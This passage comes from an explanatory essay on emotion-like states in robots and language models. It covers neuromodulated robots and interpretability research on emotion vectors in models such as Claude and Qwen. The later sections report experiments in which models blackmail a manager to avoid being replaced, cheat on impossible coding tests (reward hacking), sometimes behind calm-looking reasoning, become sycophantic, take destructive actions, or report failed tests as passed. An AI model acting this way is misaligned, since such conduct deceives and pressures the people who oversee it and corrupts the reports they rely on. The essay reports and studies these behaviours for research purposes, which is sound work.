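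An object in view activates a simulated dopamine neuron, which favours the curious behaviours. A bright light activates a serotonin neuron, which favours the anxious ones and suppresses dopamine. A bump activates both. Each important event also multiplies the background level of the chemical by 1.25, and the level then drifts back towards 1 at a rate set by a time constant. If an event raises serotonin from 1 to 1.25, the extra 0.25 falls to about 0.09 after 50 steps of roughly a second each with the normal time constant of 50, but only to about 0.18 with a time constant of 150. With a time constant of 1, the extra is gone at the next step.

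Krichmar ran the robot in the dark for four minutes at a time, with an object in the middle of the arena, and turned on the lights for ten seconds halfway through. With normal settings, the robot stayed near the walls and the docking station for the first 50 seconds after the light. By 100 seconds, it was spending over half its time crossing the arena or investigating the object. When simulated serotonin lasted longer, the robot never resumed exploring. When it faded at once, the robot soon went back to exploring. Longer-lasting simulated dopamine made the robot move into the open during or straight after the light, and short-lived dopamine made it withdrawn.

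The network also contains units that represent parts of the frontal cortex and damp down each chemical once the robot has responded to an event. After Krichmar cut the connection that damps serotonin, the robot behaved anxiously almost all the time. Cutting the one that damps dopamine made it ignore the light in about half the runs. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* reports that these results supported the hypothesis that such signals are critical for coping with stress. The results show that such a mechanism can work in a machine, but not that animals' brains work this way, because Krichmar built the connections into the network before cutting them.

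Krichmar's serotonin level is a good example of a lasting internal state that switches a robot between modes, similar to the roaming and dwelling states in the worm. Like the robot, a mouse in an unfamiliar open area stays near the borders first, according to *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*. But the robot's move away from the borders at the start of a run has little to do with becoming familiar with the room. Krichmar starts serotonin at 2 and dopamine at 1, and without further events, serotonin would fall to about 1.3 in the first minute whether or not the room was safe.

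The experiment doesn't show that this behaviour is useful either, because the robot can't run out of energy or be harmed by the light, and it gains nothing by inspecting the object. Krichmar chose the network's weights by hand and ran each setting five times. A rule that sent the robot to the wall for a minute after any bright light, and let it explore otherwise, might produce much the same behaviour. Krichmar also noted that nobody had yet tried Doya's proposal about the four neuromodulators in a behaving robot.

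Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues (2024) combine simulated dopamine with learning in *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*. They criticise Krichmar's earlier model for handling only easy tasks and leaving out pleasure and anticipation. Their own model runs on Mini, a social robot for older people. Mini has simulated needs for food, drink, sleep and entertainment. Users feed it by holding up tagged objects such as toy broccoli. Each action has its own dopamine level, which rises when Mini has a matching deficit and senses something that could reduce it. Mini learns by reinforcement to predict how rewarding each action will be, and uses the dopamine levels to choose what to do.

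Mini can therefore have a reason to play when it is fed and rested, but that reason comes from a fourth need with its own deficit. The dopamine level of an action works much like its learned value in ordinary reinforcement learning. The design shows how a robot can act when its bodily needs are met, and someone who favours explicit objectives could adopt it by changing only the names.

### Do robots need emotional modulation?

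Belkaid, Cuperlier and Gaussier (2019) make the strongest claim in the title of their paper, *Autonomous cognitive robots need emotional modulations*. They review research from psychology, neuroscience and computer modelling on how emotion and thinking influence each other, and combine it in a conceptual model called eMODUL. In this model, emotion modulates a robot's other processes, which is close to what Gros called true emotional control.

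*Emotional metacontrol of attention*, by the same team, describes a robot doing a visual search. The robot assesses how its search is going, and this assessment can produce boredom or frustration, which then changes what the robot pays attention to. If the small robot were looking for a charging station and kept scanning the same corridor without success, frustration could make it look somewhere else.

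Detecting a lack of progress is useful, because a robot that couldn't do so might search the same place until its battery ran out. But as with mood in Scheutz's work, an explicit estimate of how likely the current method is to succeed could serve the same purpose. Frustration would be better than such an estimate only if it improved many activities at once, and testing that would require a robot with several quite different tasks.

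Only experiments with robots that lack emotional modulation can show whether robots need it. Neither the evidence from psychology and neuroscience nor Gros's argument from evolution can settle that question.

### What a body adds

Physical robots show effects that a simple simulation would miss. Lones and colleagues' robot often pinned a moving resource against a wall, which made feeding easier. It also took less damage pushing past obstacles when it hit them harder, because the contact was shorter. Ávila-García and Cañamero found that a rival could end a meal just by bumping into the robot. Krichmar's robot updated its behaviour only about once a second, because its software was slow to handle the sensors and motors. A state that lasts for several seconds can keep such a robot on course when one reading is missing or wrong.

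Experimenters also remove some of this difficulty. Lewis and Cañamero attached white paper to the wall below each ball to help the robot recognise the colours more reliably. In their first set of experiments, they took breaks of at least ten minutes between runs to recharge the battery and let the motors in the robot's joints cool. The robot managed simulated hunger and thirst, while people looked after its real battery and temperature. None of the runs in these experiments lasted much more than ten minutes, which is too short for gear wear or battery ageing to change what the robot should do.

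Notomista and Egerstedt's wheeled robots recharged themselves using an explicit limit on battery level rather than hormones. Their controller is a natural comparison for the Hertfordshire designs, but none of these studies tested the two kinds side by side. The usual comparison was with the same robot with its hormones removed or its α fixed. Neither Cañamero's group nor Krichmar compared their robots with an agent trained at length to maximise survival. Gadanho's simulated robot did better when direct monitoring of its needs replaced its emotional state, which suggests that such an agent could be hard to outperform.

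In a fairer experiment, researchers would train a recurrent network to control one robot, using a simulated copy of the arena, and spend the same effort tuning a second robot with self-adjusting hormones. Both robots would then run for days on their own batteries in a building with a side room that had nothing useful in it at first but later got a second charging station. Halfway through, the researchers could add weight to both robots so that their motors ran hotter than in training. If hormones help mainly because they adapt quickly to a changed body, the robot with them should then perform better than the other. If they also give it a reason to explore, it should have found the side room before its usual charging station fails.

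## Emotion-like states in language models

In 2025 the developer Joel Zhang connected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, to the video game *Pokémon Blue* and instructed it to win. The model lost to an opponent who fights with water creatures, spent over 24 hours training two creatures that are strong against water, and then won the rematch, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025).

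An agent like this has to keep choosing between activities for days, yet nobody gave it survival variables or an emotion system. That makes language models a useful test of Gros's forecast that advanced AI would have emotions. The test isn't clean, because Zhang supplied part of the behaviour selection in writing. Zhang instructed the model to explore, the model kept a list of its current goals, and a second copy of Gemini criticised its play every 25 turns.

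Language models may also have learned something like emotions from human writing, as the agents on the virtual island could have done. A model can better predict a frustrated customer's next sentence if it represents frustration, whether or not it needs emotions to choose well.

### Finding emotions in a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across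 all the emotions. This gave them an emotion vector for each emotion, which is a pattern of activations that goes with that emotion more than with the others.

Suppose each list had only three numbers. If the average for desperate stories were (4, 1, 3) and the average for all stories were (3, 1, 1), the "desperate" vector would be (1, 0, 2). To measure desperation at a point in another text, a researcher multiplies the activations there by the matching numbers in the vector and adds up the results, so activations of (2, 5, 3) score 8. To make the model act more desperate, the researcher adds some of the vector to the activations as the model runs, which is called steering. Adding half of it gives (2.5, 5, 4), which scores 10.5. Subtracting the vector steers the model away from desperation.

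The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its tone. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and feeling great. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a separate search for emotion mechanisms that used texts without emotion words, so such words couldn't explain the differences in activation.

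### Steering what a model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues' test of preferences comes closest to behaviour selection. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair, in both orders. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

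The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been equally popular, the model would choose one of them 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector added to it, or 15 per cent of the time with the "hostile" vector added instead.

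This influence on choice is more like one of Damasio's somatic markers than a mood, because the steering attached bliss to one option at a time. A mood that raised the value of every option equally would not have changed the choice.

Steering also can't show how much a model normally relies on a vector. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a vector that tracks how much a model prefers a task. Adding the vector could make the model choose a task it would otherwise reject. But removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the model must have had other ways of making them.

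### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and reads that the company is about to replace it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives a blackmail rate of 22 per cent for an early, unreleased version of the model. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, steering the early version towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to 0.

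Williams points out that steering the model with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. Weakening the "nervous" vector made it more common, perhaps because nervousness had held the model back. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that bad moods cause bad behaviour.

The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the tests had passed. Steering towards desperation made this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, more common, and steering towards calm made it less common. A model steered towards desperation sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed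 and showed no sign of desperation.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured a similar effect in three other models. They built a vector for "this task is going badly" from 1,774 stories about everyday jobs such as tuning a piano, none of which involved cheating. Then they gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests and told them not to change the tests. These are the shares of runs in which one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheated on two such tasks, with dashes where the researchers give no figure:

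| Strength of steering | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

The vector could just be an estimate of the chance of success, like the record that Scheutz thought better than a mood. To test this, the researchers split it into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion vectors and a part that didn't. Subtracting the emotional part at a strength of 0.25 cut cheating on the first task from 97 to 33 per cent, while subtracting the same amount of the other part cut it only to 70 per cent. The emotional part therefore had more effect on cheating, at least in this model. But the steering was about ten times as strong as the vector's natural rise before a cheat, so desperation probably explains only some of the cheating that happens without steering.

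Positive emotions can also cause problems. Steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it shouldn't have. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust says that "happy" and "calm" had the same effect. An engineer who steered a model towards "calm" to prevent cheating might therefore make it more sycophantic.

### A mood kept in writing

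Emotion-like global states outlast their triggers, but these vectors mostly change with the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they represent the character's fear, and they may return to representing Claude's own situation when the story ends. The researchers found no activity that continuously represents Claude's own emotional state.

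An emotion can still persist, because a language model can use its activations for earlier tokens. In one experiment, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Just before the model replied, the "happy" vector was clearly more active in the "really good" version.

The small robot could work in the same way. Instead of a caution variable, it might have a log that it reads before every movement. As long as the log contains a line recording that its motors overheated in the corridor, the robot drives carefully. If somebody deletes that line, the robot immediately drives normally again.

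In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment, the "going badly" pattern in Qwen rose for about ten turns before a cheat and fell sharply afterwards. The model could still read all the failures in the conversation, so although the rise resembles a mood building up, it doesn't show that the state can outlast its trigger. To test this, the researchers would have to delete the failures and see whether the model still behaved differently. In Zhang's set-up, a summary replaced the record of Gemini's actions every 100 turns, so a mood could last longer than that only if it affected what the summary included.

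A mood that the agent keeps rereading might control behaviour as well as one that persists by itself. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes behaviours that carry over from one conversation turn to the next, refusal more than sycophancy.

A designer can also add a lasting mood from outside the model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model's instructions included a mood score, updated at every turn to reflect the tone of the conversation. The conversation became hostile at turn 6 and friendly again at turn 14. When the mood score had moderate inertia, it became positive again at turn 14 in all five runs. When it had high inertia, it was still negative when the conversation ended at turn 25. Subaharan measured only mood, so the study doesn't show whether a lasting mood helped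 the model choose what to do.

### Triggers, strength and direction

The vectors do better on generalisation. Claude's "desperate" vector becomes active when the model reads a desperate email, fails a test or notices that it is running out of tokens. The vector affects both blackmail and cheating. Anderson and Adolphs also look for effects on behaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers could test for these by giving a model an impossible programming task and then asking for help with something else, such as planning a holiday.

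But the triggers may be too general. Williams notes that the model uses the same vectors for its own emotions and for those of users and fictional characters. This is like the robot becoming more cautious whenever it reads about another robot overheating. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

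Intensity is easier to establish. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues told models that a fix had failed for the first time, the second time and so on, the "going badly" pattern grew stronger until about the tenth failure. Changing the number of seconds the test took, given in the same message, had no such effect. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, an earlier study of several models, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) found that more anxious prompts led to larger increases in biases such as racism and ageism. A stronger state can also lead to different behaviour. Moderate steering with "anger" made Claude more likely to blackmail the manager, but strong steering made it tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

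The vectors represent valence, though its effect on behaviour is less clear. The main difference among the 171 vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Positive and negative emotions generally pushed choices in opposite directions in the preference test, but happiness and sadness had the same effect in the blackmail test. Williams also thinks researchers haven't yet shown that positive states make a model seek more of whatever caused them.

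### Does the whole system change?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross reply to Anthropic's study. They argue that emotions help an animal interpret its situation and then reorganise how it deals with it. A frightened person pays more attention to the threat, decides faster and wants to get away. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does some of the interpreting but see no evidence of the reorganising.

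They also object that a single, consistent vector for fear looks like a learned concept, since human brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. This objection is weaker, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged across 1,200 stories per emotion, and averaging produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary.

Their main objection was fair when they published it in June 2026. They add that the structure of a language model's computation is fixed, so an emotion can't reconfigure it. That argument is insufficient, because a system with fixed wiring can still respond differently to the same input. When the worm in Flavell and colleagues' experiments switches from roaming to dwelling, its wiring stays the same, but the same smell has a different effect. The question is whether language models also change their responses in this way.

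There is little evidence that emotion-like states guide attention in language models. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave emotional words 1.89 times as much attention as other words while composing a reply. This shows that the model attends to emotional input, but an emotion would have to change what the model attends to next.

Emotion-like states have changed decision speed in at least one case. A language model uses about the same amount of computing for each token whatever its state, but it can write more or less reasoning before it acts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it think less and take more destructive actions, while frustration and paranoia made it think longer and do less damage. In animals, by contrast, fear usually makes decisions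 faster.

The best evidence on motivation comes from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues. With moderate steering in either direction, Qwen recognised just as often that the tests contradicted each other, but the steering changed how long it kept trying honest solutions before it cheated. When the researchers subtracted twice as much of the vector, the model's perception changed too. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that the test had failed. The strongest steering also lowered the model's mathematics scores, so some of these effects may be due to general damage.

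Williams describes another experiment that comes close to Anderson and Adolphs's acid test. Han and colleagues trained a small model in a maze, rewarding it for reaching some squares and penalising it for reaching others, then extracted a vector from the runs that ended badly. Adding this vector made the model express more doubt about its working on mathematics problems, refuse more requests and assign a lower probability to its answers being right. These unrelated outputs changed together, as they should if the vector is a central state. The vector had the same effects in a copy of the model that had not been trained on the maze, so the training had used a state that already existed.

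None of these experiments tested whether an emotion changes how fast a model learns. A deployed model's connections normally stay fixed, but it can still learn from examples within a conversation. Researchers could hide a rule in a series of examples, steer some copies of the model towards fear, and compare how many examples each copy needs to learn the rule.

### Panic in a video game

Most of this evidence depends on researchers changing a model's activations. In Zhang's Pokémon game, something like an emotion appeared without any such change. When Gemini's creatures were badly hurt, its written reasoning kept repeating the need to heal them or escape immediately. Comanici and colleagues call this simulated panic, and report that the model's reasoning became noticeably worse. For long stretches it did not use its pathfinder, a second instance of Gemini that plans routes. This happened often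 enough that viewers of the live stream noticed.

The behaviour resembles a robot whose overheating alarm keeps interrupting its plan to cool down. But the observation was uncontrolled, so it shows that the pattern occurs, not what causes it. Creatures tend to be badly hurt deep inside difficult dungeons, where the model might reason poorly anyway. The repetition could also impair the model's reasoning without any panic, since Comanici and colleagues describe other cases in which a mistaken idea spread through the model's goals and summaries and kept it stuck for hours. They also don't report how often it forgot the pathfinder while it was calm.

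An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could save the game at one point in a dungeon and start 200 copies of the model from there, half with healthy creatures and half with injured ones. They would then subtract a "panic" vector in half of each group. If this made the models with injured creatures use the pathfinder again, panic would be at least part of the reason they had stopped.

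In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran controlled tests of distress in nine models. They gave the models unsolvable puzzles and rejected every answer. By the eighth answer, Google's Gemma 27B's average expressed frustration had risen from 1.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Over 70 per cent of its conversations of this length showed strong distress, compared with less than 1 per cent for models from other companies. Gemma and two rival models expressed similar amounts of distress before the training that turns them into assistants. That training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

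Soligo and colleagues also removed most of the distress by training Gemma on 280 pairs of answers, each with a calm answer to prefer and a frustrated one to avoid. Across their tests, the share of highly frustrated answers fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and internal measurements suggested that the training had reduced the underlying emotion as well as its expression. Gemma's scores in mathematics and reasoning didn't fall.

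This is the kind of removal needed to test Sloman's objection, and the model did as well without its distress. But the tests were separate questions, so they don't show whether a calmer Gemma would be better or worse at deciding when to give up on a task lasting days. Qwen's failure to recognise failed tests is a reason to check, because an agent that can't tell it is failing has no reason to try something else.

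Language models can do long and varied tasks, although nobody designed them to have emotions. But they learned emotion-like representations from human text, and these influence their choices, sometimes for the worse, so the models aren't examples of capable agents without emotion-like states. The representations aren't evidence that capable agents need such states either, because a model that learns to predict people would probably acquire them even if it didn't need them. To settle the question, researchers would need an equally capable agent that had never learned from people.
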